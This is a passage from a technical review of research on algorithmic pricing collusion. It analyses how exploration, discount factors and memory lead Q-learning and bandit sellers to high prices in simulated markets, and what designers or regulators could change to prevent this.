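*Artificial Intelligence and Spontaneous Collusion* (Banchio and Mantegazza, 2022) shows how this can go wrong in a small pricing game. Two sellers with no costs each choose a price of 2 or 0.50. The number of units sold is 3 minus the lower price. Customers buy only from the cheaper seller, or half from each if the prices are equal. Each seller earns 1 if both charge 2, and 0.625 if both charge 0.50. If only one charges 0.50, it earns 1.25 and the other earns nothing, so the low price earns more whatever the rival does.

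Suppose both sellers start by rating each price at 2, have a learning rate of 0.5, care only about current profit and try the high price first. They each earn 1, and the high price's rating falls to 1.5. Next they both try the low price and earn 0.625, which lowers its rating to 1.31. The high price's rating falls to 1.25 in the third period, and the low price's rating falls to 0.97 in the fourth. From then on both sellers charge the high price of 2, because its rating falls toward 1 but stays above 0.97. Neither seller has ever earned the 1.25 that comes from charging the low price alone, because they always tried it in the same period.

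In their 2023 reply to critics, Calvano and colleagues compared random exploration with optimistic initial values. Their sellers had no memory and offered identical products, at a unit cost of 1, to customers who would pay up to 2. They chose from 15 prices, and the lowest one above cost was about 1.07. Under random exploration, the sellers nearly always settled at 1.07 and never more than one step above it. With 100 possible prices, they ended almost exactly at cost. With optimistic initial values, drawn at random so that the sellers were not perfectly synchronized, prices stayed far above cost. When the two methods were mixed, prices were closer to cost the more weight random exploration had, in line with what Asker, Fershtman and Pakes found when they added random experiments to optimistic agents.

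With α = 0.3 and β = 4 × 10⁻⁴, each of these memoryless agents tried every price about 167 times at random. Calvano and colleagues give the same β for agents with one period of memory, but for those agents the visits formula gives only 0.2 random visits per entry, a hundredth of the 2020 figure. Either those agents left most of their tables unexplored or the printed value is an error, so the comparison is most reliable for agents without memory. The paper also defines ε as the probability of not exploring, the reverse of the usual convention.

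### How agents fall into step

Random exploration can also leave agents cooperating if there is too little of it. Banchio and Mantegazza showed this for Q-learners without memory in a prisoner's dilemma. Each agent has 2 dollars, which it can keep or put into a shared pool. The pool is multiplied by a factor g, between 1 and 2, and the agents split it equally. With g = 1.8, each agent ends with 3.60 dollars if both contribute and 2.00 if both keep their money. If only one contributes, it ends with 1.80 and the other with 3.80. An agent therefore gains 0.20 by defecting, which here means keeping its money, whatever the other does, although both are better off if both contribute than if both defect.

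Let both agents explore at a constant rate of 0.1. Half of their random choices land on the action they already prefer, so they take the other action 5 percent of the time and update its rating one nineteenth as often. The result is a cycle:

1. Both agents rate contributing higher. About one period in twenty, an agent keeps its money and does slightly better, so its rating of keeping slowly climbs.
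2. In one agent, keeping overtakes contributing, and that agent now keeps its money nearly every period. Its partner is left contributing alone, lowers its rating of contributing quickly and switches too.
3. Both agents now keep their money and earn 2.00. They revise the rating of keeping almost every period, so it drops fast. They rarely contribute, so that rating hardly moves and still reflects the time when both were contributing.
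4. Keeping falls below contributing in both agents at nearly the same time, and they go back to contributing together.

Banchio and Mantegazza use the term "spontaneous coupling" for agents that choose their experiments independently but whose ratings move together, because each agent's payoffs depend on what the other is doing. An onlooker would see one agent defect, the other match it, and both return to cooperation, which looks like punishment. But the response comes entirely from the agents updating their ratings, so it would disappear if a tester froze their policies.

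Coupling is possible only when the exploration rate is below

1 − √((2 − g)/g)

At or above this threshold, both agents end up preferring to defect, whatever their starting ratings. Below it, some starting ratings still lead to defection and others lead into the cycle. (Two later sentences in the paper reverse the inequality, but the proposition and the worked case agree on the direction given here.) The threshold is 0.10 for g = 1.1, 0.42 for g = 1.5 and 0.67 for g = 1.8, so guaranteeing defection takes more exploration when defecting gains the agents less.

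Moderate increases in exploration only slightly reduce the share of time in which both agents prefer to contribute. For g = 1.8, the paper's formula gives a share of 99 percent at an exploration rate of 0.1, 97 percent at 0.3, 90 percent at 0.5 and 79 percent at 0.6. At 0.67 the cycle vanishes. Banchio and Mantegazza note that work on Q-learning in games usually sets the rate at 0.1 or less.

Their proof assumes that the agents start with identical ratings and replaces the jumps of real learning with a smooth approximation. When the starting ratings differ, the dynamics become chaotic, but the cycle persists and the agents cooperate about as often. *Less than meets the eye* also attributes high prices to simultaneous experiments, and finds that high prices can emerge rapidly among agents with no memory or foresight.

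### Deterministic exploration and noise

How closely the agents' actions match also determines the outcome for bandit algorithms, a simpler family of learners. A bandit algorithm chooses repeatedly from a fixed set of options, using only the rewards it has received from each so far. In *The Illusion of Collusion*, Douglas, Provost and Sundararajan (2026) let two bandit algorithms play a prisoner's dilemma with a high and a low price. Neither agent has any information that a rival exists. Each rates a price by the simple average of all the rewards it has earned at that price.

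Rescale the payoffs so that a seller gets 1 if it alone charges the low price and 0 if it alone charges the high one. Let R be the payoff when both charge the high price and P when both charge the low one. Write h for the share of an agent's high-price periods in which the rival also charged the high price, and l for the matching share of its low-price periods. The high price has averaged R·h and the low price 1 − (1 − P)·l, so the high price looks better when

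R·h + (1 − P)·l > 1

At the benchmark's competitive and monopoly prices, R is about 0.88 and P about 0.42. If the rival's choices are unrelated to the agent's own, h and l add up to 1, and the left side is a weighted average of 0.88 and 0.58. This is always below 1, so the agent correctly rates the low price higher. If their choices always match, the left side is 1.46 and the high price looks better to the agent.

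Two copies of the same deterministic algorithm with the same history make the same choice and receive the same payoff, so their histories stay identical. They therefore only ever compare R with P. Douglas and colleagues proved that such a pair always ends up preferring the high price. The result covers upper-confidence-bound algorithms, which add a bonus to the average payoff of any option they have seldom tried and pick the option with the highest total. For suitable settings of the bonus, it holds even when the agents break ties at random.

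Small differences between the agents weaken the effect without removing it. When the agents had different exploration bonuses, 41 percent of 73,000 simulated games ended with both preferring the high price. When one agent started up to 99 rounds before the other, 38 percent of 71,000 games ended that way. The outcome varied erratically with the exact settings, so a designer could not rely on slightly mismatched algorithms to protect customers.

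At the other extreme, agents that keep exploring at any constant rate above zero always learn to prefer the low price in the long run, though the guarantee gives no time by which this happens. In the coupling result, a constant rate of 0.1 was far too low. The results probably differ because the agents average payoffs differently. In Banchio and Mantegazza's model, every new payoff has the same weight, so the rating of a rarely chosen action lags behind. With plain averages, a rarely chosen action has a short record, so each new trial shifts its rating more, which roughly cancels the lag.

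Agents that choose prices at random for a fixed number of rounds and then commit to the one that looks better are between these extremes. The chance that both agents commit to the high price falls exponentially with the number of random rounds. With the benchmark payoffs, it is about 0.1 percent after 100 rounds, according to an approximation by Douglas and colleagues.

When exploration instead decays gradually, both agents learn early on that the low price is better and charge it together, so its average profit falls toward P. They then try the high price only when experimenting, which they do less and less. If the decay is slow, the rival happens to match about a quarter of those trials, so the high price's average settles near R/4. If P is lower than R/4, the high price eventually looks better to both agents, and by then they have nearly stopped experimenting. Slower decay does not prevent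 this. The benchmark's two prices avoid it because P is 0.42, well above R/4 at 0.22, but a market in which price competition destroys most of the profit would not.

Noise in the payoffs can also disrupt the matching. Hansen, Misra and Pai (2021), in *Algorithmic Collusion: Supracompetitive Prices via Independent Algorithms*, studied sellers whose algorithms ran price experiments and ignored competitors' prices. Long-run prices rose to the joint monopoly level when the experiments were informative, but stayed close to the competitive level when noise obscured the results. Douglas and colleagues saw a similar effect with logit demand and 100 prices. Their upper-confidence-bound agents charged the highest available price when payoffs were noiseless, but with noise they generally charged less than agents that explored at random and then committed.

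A designer who trains such algorithms in a noiseless simulator removes this protection. Noise may matter less for agents with memory. When Calvano and colleagues added random shifts in demand to their benchmark, the profit gain fell only from 0.85 to 0.80, or to 0.70 with larger shifts. But those shifts affected both sellers in the same way, so they are a weak test of whether noise can desynchronize agents.

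### What happens when exploration stops

Once an agent stops exploring, it can no longer correct its ratings of the prices it does not charge. Chica, Guo and Lerman (2026), in *Learning to Charge More*, worked out when this fixes a high price permanently. Any number of Q-learning sellers with one period of memory explore for a set number of periods and then always charge their highest-rated price. Take a price c that pays every seller more than the competitive price does when all of them charge it. All sellers charge c forever if two conditions hold for each of them when exploration ends:

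- c has the highest rating, both in the row for the last exploratory prices and in the row where everyone charged c.
- In the row where everyone charged c, no other price has a rating above π(c)/(1 − δ), the value of earning the profit from c forever.

The first condition makes every seller choose c from the start. Sellers then update only the rating of c, which moves toward π(c)/(1 − δ), and the second condition ensures that it never falls below the rating of any alternative. Both conditions concern what the table contains, so the lock-in holds even if undercutting would be highly profitable in the actual market.

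At the benchmark's monopoly price and a discount factor of 0.95, π(c)/(1 − δ) is 6.75. The benchmark's initial values never exceed 6.28, so a price that an agent has not yet tried in that row cannot violate the second condition. The same is true for any shared price of about 1.74 or higher. Optimistic initial values would violate the condition until the agent had tried every alternative in that row. But trying a price at the wrong moment can mislead the agent, as the two-price example showed.

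Chica and colleagues also proved that learning can reach these conditions from a blank table in which every rating is zero. Their agents explore by softmax, the temperature-based rule that Waltman and Kaymak used, and choose each price with a probability proportional to e^(rating/T). If exploration lasts L periods, the probability of lock-in at c is at least

the product, over all L periods and all n sellers, of 1 / (1 + (m − 1) · e^(−y/T))

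where y is a lower bound on the rating that c has built up by that period. The bound comes from one path, on which every seller happens to draw c in every exploratory period. Along it, nobody ever tries to undercut. Less exploration, faster learning and a more profitable c all raise the bound.

This proves that lock-in can happen but gives almost no information about how often. In the first two periods y is zero, so each seller draws c with probability 1/m. With two sellers and 15 prices, the bound is at most 1 in 50,625. The same argument also allows lock-in at the competitive price if sellers make some profit there, and which price they lock into depends on their random draws. A companion result for tables with random initial values is narrower still, because it requires the learning rates over the whole exploratory phase to add up to less than 0.25. Two periods at the benchmark's rate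 of 0.15 already exceed that.

Chica and colleagues extend the lock-in conditions to exploration that decays fast enough, as it does in the benchmark. There an agent makes about 250,000 random choices in all, and after 3.1 million periods it can expect to make only one more. But they add that long exploration changes why the second condition holds. After a short phase, undercutting has a low rating because the agent never tried it, whereas after a long one the agent has tried it many times and the low rating can reflect the price wars that followed. The lock-in is the same in both cases, so a tester cannot tell from it whether punishment is involved.

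### When exploration lowers prices and when it raises them

Abada, Lambin and Tchakarov (2024) argue in *Collusion by mistake* that insufficient exploration explains much of the apparent collusion. They show that agents without memory in a prisoner's dilemma do not end up cooperating if they explore at a constant rate for an unlimited time. If exploration fades too quickly, and at some point both agents happen to rate cooperation above defection, they never learn to compete. Fading too quickly is enough to cause this but not necessary, since it also happened to agents with slowly decaying exploration in Douglas and colleagues' simulations. Abada and Lambin (2020) had already suggested that imperfect exploration caused high prices among algorithms that operate batteries, and considered how a regulator might intervene during learning.

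Abada and colleagues then simulated Q-learners with one period of memory in a market where sellers choose quantities. The exploration rate declined to a final value of 0.1, 1 or 10 percent, and agents that explored more cooperated less. The researchers recommend ruling out insufficient exploration as the cause of cooperation before looking for punishment.

This advice is sound, but in the three-seller benchmark more exploration raised profits. This is partly because the competitive price is the only equilibrium for agents without memory or concern for the future, whereas patient agents with memory can also learn to punish undercutting. In the 2023 experiments, Calvano and colleagues found that agents with memory that explored randomly reached competitive prices when the discount factor was low, and more than 80 percent of monopoly profits when it was high enough.

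That does not explain why Abada and colleagues' agents, which did have memory, cooperated less when they explored more. Their experiment changed the final exploration rate, whereas the benchmark sweep changed β, which sets how quickly exploration fades. A smaller β gives agents more experience, but exploration still fades to nothing, and the agents can then coordinate without random disturbances. With a final rate of 10 percent, the disturbances continue, and at least one of two agents explores in 19 percent of periods. Benchmark agents need five to seven periods to restore high prices after a disturbance, but the chance that neither agent explores for six periods in a row is only 28 percent. At a final rate of 0.1 percent, that chance is 99 percent.

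Persistent exploration can therefore undermine punishment as well as reveal the gains from undercutting. The two-price simulations by den Boer and colleagues also support this, since win-stay-lose-shift spread only once exploration had declined. This way of reconciling the two experiments remains a conjecture, because they also used different markets and neither varied the total amount of exploration separately from its final rate.

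On this evidence, a designer who wants to protect outsiders should keep some random exploration going permanently rather than rely on a longer training phase in which exploration eventually fades out. Customers would still pay more than the competitive price on average, because most random prices are above it. The benchmark's price grid is centred midway between the competitive and monopoly prices, so agents that otherwise charge the competitive price would have an average price index of half their exploration rate. An exploration rate of 0.1 would give an index of 0.05, well below the 0.67 that trained benchmark pairs reach. Ruling out coupling when g is 1.8 requires an exploration rate of 0.67, which would give an index of about a third.

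Sellers also have a reason to switch exploration off. Douglas and colleagues point out that in a stable market, an agent that never stops experimenting keeps losing money on options it has already learned are worse, and that standard algorithms avoid this by exploring less over time. *Algorithmic collusion with endogenous exploration* (2023) therefore treats the exploration rate as something owners choose strategically.

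## Setting the discount factor

A price war deters a seller only if the seller values profits in later periods, and the discount factor δ sets how much weight those profits get. Lowering δ might therefore protect customers by weakening the deterrent, and prices do fall in simulations when δ falls. But δ also changes how the agents learn, and prices fall in much the same way among agents that cannot retaliate.

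### How patient sellers must be

Suppose two sellers charge the monopoly price and both switch to the competitive price forever if either undercuts. A seller that cooperates earns the monopoly profit π_M every period, which is worth π_M/(1 − δ). A seller that undercuts earns a higher profit π_D once and the competitive profit π_N from then on, worth π_D + δ · π_N/(1 − δ). Cooperating pays at least as well when

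δ ≥ (π_D − π_M) / (π_D − π_N)

In the benchmark, the threshold is (0.412 − 0.3375)/(0.412 − 0.223), or about 0.39. Chica and colleagues proved that above the threshold, grim trigger is an equilibrium in every situation, including after a price cut, for any number of sellers. They also proved that charging a high price whatever rivals do is not an equilibrium at any discount factor, unless that price is already an equilibrium of the one-round game.

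The threshold of 0.39 applies to the monopoly price. Lower prices need less patience because undercutting them gains less. The benchmark's demand formula gives these thresholds if sellers can choose any price:

| Shared price | Profit gain | Lowest δ, permanent punishment | Lowest δ, one period of punishment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.60 | 0.43 | 0.10 | 0.11 |
| 1.70 | 0.71 | 0.17 | 0.21 |
| 1.775 | 0.87 | 0.24 | 0.32 |
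| 1.88 | 0.99 | 0.34 | 0.52 |
| 1.925 (monopoly) | 1.00 | 0.39 | 0.65 |

So there should be no sharp change at a discount factor of 0.39. Sellers with a factor of 0.35 could still sustain a price of 1.88 and collect 99 percent of the monopoly gain. Even if they punished for only one period, they could sustain 1.775, the average price of trained benchmark pairs.

### What the simulations show

Calvano and colleagues varied only the discount factor, δ, in their benchmark. As they lowered it to 0.35, the profit gain fell smoothly from over 80 percent to 16 percent. The price grid alone can produce a gain of about 12 percent, so the agents were pricing almost competitively at δ = 0.35.

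This agrees with the theory in direction but not in size. At δ = 0.35 the agents could have sustained nearly the full monopoly gain, but they got almost none of it, so the sweep doesn't locate the δ below which punishment can no longer work. Two other results fit the theory even less well. The profit gain rose again slightly as δ fell below 0.35, and it dropped as δ came very close to 1.

Calvano and colleagues think the rise at low δ comes from a side effect on learning. Suppose a seller keeps charging its highest-rated price and keeps returning to the same row of its table. The Q-learning update then simplifies to

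Q ← [1 − α(1 − δ)] · Q + α · π

Each update closes a fraction α(1 − δ) of the gap between the rating and its long-run value, π/(1 − δ). This fraction is the effective weight on new information, and it depends heavily on δ. With the benchmark's learning rate of 0.15:

| δ | Effective weight α(1 − δ) | Updates needed to halve the gap |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.15 | 4 |
| 0.35 | 0.0975 | 7 |
| 0.95 | 0.0075 | 92 |
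| 0.999 | 0.00015 | 4,600 |

An agent with δ = 0.35 is less patient than one with δ = 0.95, but it also responds to current profits 13 times as fast. Fast updating can hurt while rivals are still experimenting, because a few unrepresentative profits are enough to change a rating. This is the conjectured reason for the rise at low δ. Near δ = 1, ratings barely move, and Frick adds that the table entries become large enough to cause numerical problems.

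A cleaner sweep would hold the effective weight constant, but exploration would then have to fade more slowly too. Keeping the weight at 0.0075 when δ is 0.35 requires a learning rate of about 0.0115. At that rate, the benchmark's 21.5 random visits per entry would leave the initial values with 78 percent of the weight, compared with 3 percent in the original. Reducing that share to 3 percent would take about 300 visits, so exploration would have to fade about 14 times more slowly.

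*How Learning Selects Equilibria and When It Leads to Collusion* (2026) shows the same dependence. It proves that a temporary punishment scheme is an equilibrium if δ exceeds a threshold, the sellers' recall is long enough and there is little enough noise. But the learning parameters in the proof are set separately for each game, with a tolerance that depends on 1/(1 − δ). So a given learning algorithm does not necessarily start to collude once δ passes the threshold.

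### Does sensitivity to δ reveal punishment?

In 2023, Calvano and colleagues used the discount factor, δ, to distinguish high prices sustained by the threat of punishment from high prices that persist because sellers fail to undercut each other. When two sellers offer identical products at the same high price, either can nearly double its profit by slightly undercutting the other, so the threat of permanent punishment can sustain that price only if δ is at least about one half.

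Agents that explored at random set high prices only when the discount factor δ was high, but agents with optimistic initial values set high prices even when δ was near 0. The threat of a price war cannot explain that second result, because agents with δ near 0 give almost no weight to future profits.

The prices of the agents that explored at random depended on patience, but this alone does not show that punishment supported them, because δ can also raise prices without punishment. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso point out that the "genuine" label rested on this dependence as well as on the forced-cut test.

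Xu and Zhao (2024), in *On Mechanism Underlying Algorithmic Collusion*, tested this with agents that had no memory. Two sellers with no costs chose among ten prices from 0.10 to 1.00, and the cheaper one served the whole market. Under the usual theory, δ should make no difference here because agents without memory cannot retaliate. Each agent tried every price about 1,000 times at random, so a lack of early exploration did not seem to be the problem.

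At δ = 0, the average final price never exceeded 0.20, whatever the learning rate and exploration decay. It was about 0.20 at δ = 0.5, 0.54 at δ = 0.69 and 0.80 at δ = 0.83. A higher discount factor therefore raised prices substantially, even though retaliation was impossible.

This seems to contradict the finding by Calvano and colleagues that memoryless agents price competitively if they explore at random. The discount factor may explain the difference. According to Xu and Zhao, the memoryless agents in the 2020 benchmark study had a δ of zero, and the 2023 paper gives no δ for its own memoryless runs.

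### How discounting inflates estimates

Xu and Zhao's explanation starts with the term δ · max Q in the update. When an agent tries a price, that price's new rating includes the highest rating in the table, multiplied by δ. Early on, when agents mostly price at random, this pulls all ten ratings toward the same high level. In one run with δ = 0.95, they gathered around 6.5. The best fixed price against a random rival is worth only 5.5, so the ratings were too high from the start. A likely cause is that the maximum tends to select the price with the luckiest results so far.

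These ratings become much more misleading once the agents start to compete. A seller that wins the whole market at price p earns p every period, and its rating moves toward p/(1 − δ). It keeps charging p only if that value exceeds its second-highest rating, Q₂. The lowest price it will stick with is therefore

sustainable price = (1 − δ) · Q₂

To maintain a rating near 6.5, a price must earn 0.05 × 6.5, or about 0.33, per period. If the seller undercuts to 0.30 and takes every customer, that price's rating sinks toward 6.0, and the seller eventually abandons it. Two sellers who share the market at the same price each earn half as much, so they need a price twice as high, about 0.65, to maintain the same rating.

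The resulting price pattern resembles what economists call an Edgeworth cycle, a series of small undercuts followed by a jump:

1. The sellers undercut each other in turn, since whoever is cheaper earns everything and the other's ratings fall.
2. The price drops below the sustainable level. The winner's rating now falls too, and both sellers move to higher prices.
3. If they land on different prices, undercutting starts again.
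4. Eventually they happen to land on the same high price. Its rating rises above all the others, and by then they experiment too rarely to leave.

Suppose they meet at 0.80. The rating of 0.80 climbs to 0.40/0.05 = 8.0, while 0.70 is still rated 6.5. If one seller tries 0.70 and wins the market, the new rating is

0.85 × 6.5 + 0.15 × (0.70 + 0.95 × 8.0) = 6.77

The experiment earned 0.70 instead of 0.40, but the seller still goes back to 0.80. It would take about 12 such experiments for 0.70 to overtake it, and an agent whose exploration is fading may never run that many.

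This account also explains why patience matters so much. Each downward update lowers a losing seller's best rating by 15 percent at δ = 0 but by only 0.75 percent at δ = 0.95. Impatient agents therefore correct their inflated estimates quickly and keep undercutting, while patient agents hold on to theirs for a long time and can get stuck at each rebound.

An experiment that changed the lowest price the sellers could charge provides good evidence for this mechanism. If sellers abandon prices below about 0.33 because those prices cannot sustain their ratings, then removing those prices should end the rebounds. Xu and Zhao found that raising the minimum from 0.27 to 0.34 lowered the average final price from 0.83 to 0.34. The right minimum depends on how inflated the ratings are, though, so a regulator would need to know a good deal about the algorithms to choose it.

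The high prices are not permanent if agents keep exploring. Xu and Zhao proved for a class of games including this one that, at a sufficiently small constant exploration rate, agents spend almost all their time at the lowest price in the long run, whatever δ is. But reaching that outcome can take extremely long. In their simulations of 100 billion periods at an exploration rate of one in a million, prices were close to competitive when δ was below roughly 0.75, but still averaged more than 0.55 when it was above 0.8. Running ten times as many periods barely changed this threshold.

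A later version of the paper, *Memoryless Algorithmic Collusion* (2024), describes the return to competition as a random walk. A higher discount factor δ makes the walk longer. The length of the delay depends on how strongly each step tends toward competition. In one prisoner's dilemma with slow learning, the delay was modest even at δ = 0.99.

It is less certain that the cycle account explains the benchmark agents, because they have memory and sell products that are not identical, but the benchmark figures give it some support. The highest initial rating is 6.28, while competitive profits are worth only 4.46, less than an agent would have learned to expect against random rivals. Two sellers must both charge about 1.74 to earn profits worth 6.28 each, and trained pairs charge 1.775 on average.

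Xu and Zhao gave their agents one period of memory. This raised the average price when δ was below 0.65 and lowered it when δ was above 0.65, although punishment should work best when sellers are patient (high δ). This is only weak evidence against punishment because the agents with memory had far larger tables and only about 27 random visits per entry.

### Objectives without a discount factor

Some algorithms, such as Frick's neural-network agents, have no δ and maximise average profit per period instead. They rate an action by adding up how far later profits exceed or fall short of the long-run average. A loss ten periods after an undercut counts as much as an equal immediate gain, so these agents are as patient as possible, and removing δ in this way does not weaken a threat of punishment.

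A tester still has to choose a δ to judge whether a deviation is profitable. Frick gives the example of a seller that gains 20 percent in one period and is never punished. Over 100 periods its average gain is 0.2 percent, while at δ = 0.95 its discounted gain is about 1 percent. If the tester lowers δ, more deviations look profitable even though the agents have not changed. Results for agents trained without discounting should therefore come with the δ used in the test.

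The discount factor δ is also hard to interpret without knowing the length of a period. Frick calculates that if prices change every half hour, a seemingly patient δ of 0.99 gives profits a year away a weight of about 10⁻⁷⁷. A firm that discounts by 10 percent a year has a δ of 0.95 only if each period lasts almost six months. With hourly pricing, its δ would be 0.999988, and a Q-learner with the benchmark's learning rate would need about 380,000 updates to halve the gap in a rating.

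A firm's own discount factor depends on how long an undercut goes unanswered. At a discount rate of 10 percent a year, it falls to 0.39 only if rivals take about nine years to respond. Almost all real sellers are therefore patient enough for the threat of a permanent price war to deter them. A low δ in a seller's pricing software would be a design choice with little relation to the owner's actual preferences.

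### What a run with δ = 0 can show

If prices stay well above the competitive level at δ = 0, and the price grid doesn't account for the gap, the cause is that the agents failed to learn, as Waltman and Kaymak's quantity-setting agents did.

If prices fall to the competitive level, the designer learns much less, because setting δ to zero removes both punishment and inflated estimates, and either may have supported the earlier prices. To help separate them, the designer can run a second control that keeps δ at its original value and removes the agents' memory. If prices stay high, these agents can reach them without retaliation. If prices fall, punishment becomes more plausible, and the designer can check for it by calculating the best-response gain of the original agents. Each control needs enough exploration for its own table size and effective learning weight, or the designer will mistake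 a change in learning for a change in incentives.

In the benchmark market, the remedy of setting δ = 0 does not interfere with the seller's task, because demand and costs are the same every period and foresight is useful only for anticipating the rival. Most real tasks give a seller other uses for foresight, such as holding stock for next week or charging less now to win customers who will return. For this reason, Xu and Zhao doubt that firms could do without a positive δ.

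Reducing δ partway doesn't avoid the problem. The designer would have to set δ below 0.24 to make even permanent punishment too weak to support a price of 1.775. At that level, profit three periods away counts for about 1 percent of its value. But an investment that costs 1 now and returns 0.1 in every later period is worth making only if δ is above 0.91. An agent patient enough to make that investment is also patient enough to sustain the monopoly price, even with punishments that last a single period.

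## Deciding what agents remember and observe

An agent can punish a price cut only if the cut changes the state the agent looks up in its table. The designer controls this by choosing the memory length k and which prices the agent sees. These choices also set the size of the table, and so how much experience the agent gathers about each entry. So when prices change after a change in memory, the cause may be weaker punishment or a difference in learning.

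### Removing memory

When Calvano and colleagues removed their agents' memory, the profit gain was only slightly above the 0.12 that the price grid alone can produce. They argue that agents must have learned more sophisticated strategies if they price competitively when that is the only equilibrium, but not when others exist.

Removing memory takes away an agent's ability to retaliate, but it also shrinks its table from 3,375 entries to 15. At the benchmark's exploration decay, a memoryless agent tries each entry at random about 17,000 times, nearly 800 times as often as an agent with one period of memory. That extra experience alone could have lowered prices. A fairer control would make exploration fade much faster, with β near 0.003, so that each entry gets about 21 random visits, as it does for the agent with memory.

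Xu and Zhao say these runs also used a discount factor of zero. Their own memoryless agents kept prices high when they were patient, and memoryless agents with optimistic initial values also kept prices high. Removing memory rules out retaliation, but it doesn't guarantee competitive prices.

### From defection to cooperation with one period of memory

One period of memory is enough for agents to learn a strategy that punishes defection. Bertrand, Duque and colleagues (2025) proved in *Self-Play Q-Learners Can Provably Collude in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma* that Q-learners that start by always defecting can learn Pavlov. In this strategy, also called win-stay-lose-shift, a player cooperates only if both players made the same choice last round.

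The proof uses a table with four rows, one for each pair of choices in the last round. Write CC for the row where both cooperated, DD for the row where both defected, and r for the payoff in each case. An agent that defects alone earns r_DC. Pavlov is an equilibrium if exploration is rare enough and

δ > (r_DC − r_CC) / (r_CC − r_DD)

The numerator is the gain from defecting once, and the denominator is the loss from the single round of mutual defection that follows. In the shared-pool game with g = 1.8, the payoffs are 3.8 for defecting alone, 3.6 for mutual cooperation and 2.0 for mutual defection, so δ must exceed 0.125. For the benchmark's competitive and monopoly prices, the threshold is about 0.27.

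The agents must also start with suitable ratings. Both begin by preferring to defect in every row, and the last round was DD. The remaining conditions, with their values for g = 1.8 and δ = 0.6, are:

- The rating of cooperating after DD lies above r_DD/(1 − δ), the value of defecting forever, and below the value of alternating between the two outcomes. Here it must be between 5 and 6.5.
- The rating of cooperating after CC lies above that same alternating value and below r_CC/(1 − δ), the value of cooperating forever. Here it must be between 6.5 and 9.
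- The rating of defecting after DD is below the rating of cooperating after CC.

These ratings are hopeful about cooperation, but they stay below what lasting cooperation would earn, so they do not count as optimistic initial values.

Suppose the ratings after DD are 7 for defecting and 6 for cooperating, and those after CC are 8.5 and 8. With a learning rate of 0.1 and no exploration, the update rule gives this sequence:

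| Period | Last round | Both now | Rating that changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–17 | DD | Defect | Defecting after DD: 7.00 to just under 6.00 |
| 18 | DD | Cooperate | Cooperating after DD: 6.00 to 6.27 |
| 19 | CC | Defect | Defecting after CC: 8.50 to 8.23 |
| 20 | DD | Cooperate | Cooperating after DD: 6.27 to 6.50 |
| 21 | CC | Defect | Defecting after CC: 8.23 to 7.99 |
| 22 | DD | Cooperate | Cooperating after DD: 6.50 to 6.69 |
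| 23 onwards | CC | Cooperate | Cooperating after CC: 8.00, rising toward 9 |

Mutual defection yields less than the agents expected, so they lower its rating until cooperation is rated higher. They then alternate between the two until defecting after mutual cooperation also yields less than they expected. From period 22, they cooperate in every round.

The conditions are sufficient but not necessary. Bertrand and colleagues suggest setting the table's initial values by training against a partner that chooses at random, as the benchmark does. In this game, that gives 7.25 for defecting and 7.05 for cooperating in every row. These values violate the conditions, but the same arithmetic still leads to permanent cooperation from period 10.

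The agents in this example never visit the two rows in which one player defected alone. They would defect there only because their initial ratings favoured defection everywhere, so the punishing half of Pavlov is left over from the start. It would still work as a deterrent, because Pavlov is an equilibrium even after a unilateral defection. Agents can therefore sustain coordination with a threat of punishment that they didn't learn by punishing or being punished.

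Bertrand and colleagues extend the result to agents that explore. If the learning rate α and the exploration rate are small enough, the agents very probably reach Pavlov or lose-shift in a number of periods proportional to 1/α. Lose-shift cooperates only after mutual defection, so two agents using it alternate between cooperating and defecting, and it is not an equilibrium. The proof bounds how often the agents experiment, so the ratings in rarely visited rows stay close to their initial values. In simulations, cooperation disappeared when agents took their lower-rated action 20 percent of the time, which is equivalent to an exploration rate of 0.4 with two actions.

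The theorem's main limitation is that it assumes self-play, in which both players act from one shared table. Without exploration they always make the same choice, so neither can defect alone. The theorem therefore covers two copies of one program, but not sellers who train separately. Bertrand and colleagues cite simulations in which agents with separate tables switch between strategies but play Pavlov (win-stay-lose-shift) most of the time. This is in line with den Boer and colleagues' finding that 41 percent of two-price runs ended in that strategy.

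### Equal and unequal memories

Real competitors may differ in how much they remember. Siegieda (2026), in *Convergence to multiple price equilibria in algorithmic collusion*, varied the memory of one seller in a market where two sellers take turns changing their prices. They have no costs and choose among seven prices from 0 to 1. The seller with the lower price, p, sells 1 − p units and the other sells nothing. If their prices are equal, they split the market. The monopoly price is 1/2.

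A seller with no memory learns a single price. A seller with one period of memory sees its rival's last price, and a seller with two periods also sees its own previous price. Siegieda ran each pairing 1,000 times and grouped the runs by their final behaviour. The last two rows below are averages over those groups.

| Final behaviour | One period each | One period against none | One period against two |
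|---|---|---|---|
| Both charge 1/6 | 0% | 74.2% | 0% |
| Both charge 1/3 | 42.0% | 16.4% | 40.6% |
| Both charge 1/2 (monopoly) | 25.2% | 8.4% | 51.2% |
| Both charge 2/3 | 3.3% | 1.0% | 3.2% |
| Price cycle | 29.5% | 0% | 5.0% |
| Average price charged | 0.42 | 0.23 | 0.44 |
| Average of the lower price | 0.38 | 0.23 | 0.42 |

With equal memories, the average price of 0.42 is typical of almost none of the runs. It is also not what customers pay, since they buy from the cheaper seller. In the cycling runs, the lower price averages only 0.30, so customers pay less than when both sellers settle at 1/3. Siegieda nevertheless calls the harm to consumers in the cycling runs severe, where the two prices together average 0.46, close to the monopoly price.

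Unequal memory reduces price cycling, but its effect on prices depends on whether the second seller has more memory or less. Siegieda concludes more broadly that it stabilises collusion. Siegieda also writes that prices are higher when one seller has no memory than when both have equal memories, but the paper's tables show the reverse. Removing one seller's memory moved about three quarters of the runs to a price of 1/6. Siegieda calls this price slightly supracompetitive because it earns sellers slightly more than the most competitive price cycle. It is also a Nash equilibrium if the sellers set prices once and simultaneously, since a seller can undercut it only by charging nothing.

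In the other 26 percent of those runs, the memoryless seller charges 1/3 or more and cannot respond to an undercut. Prices are high in these runs because the rival fails to undercut, although it could earn 25 percent more by undercutting 1/3, or 78 percent more by undercutting 1/2, as long as the memoryless seller's price stayed fixed.

Giving one seller a second period of memory doubled the share of runs at the monopoly price. Too little learning experience is unlikely to have caused the increase, because the larger table has only 343 entries and each gets more than a dozen random visits. The added information may have helped the seller coordinate, but Siegieda did not test a pair with two periods each, so the experiment can't separate the effect of more memory from the effect of unequal memory.

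### Larger tables and thinner experience

That market is small enough for two periods of memory to take little computation. In general, a table has m^(nk) rows for m prices, n sellers and k periods of memory, and each row has m entries. The last column below shows random visits, calculated as before at the benchmark's exploration decay. With two sellers, a random visit requires five random prices when agents remember two periods, instead of three when they remember one.

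| Sellers | Prices | Memory | Rows | Entries | Random visits per entry |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
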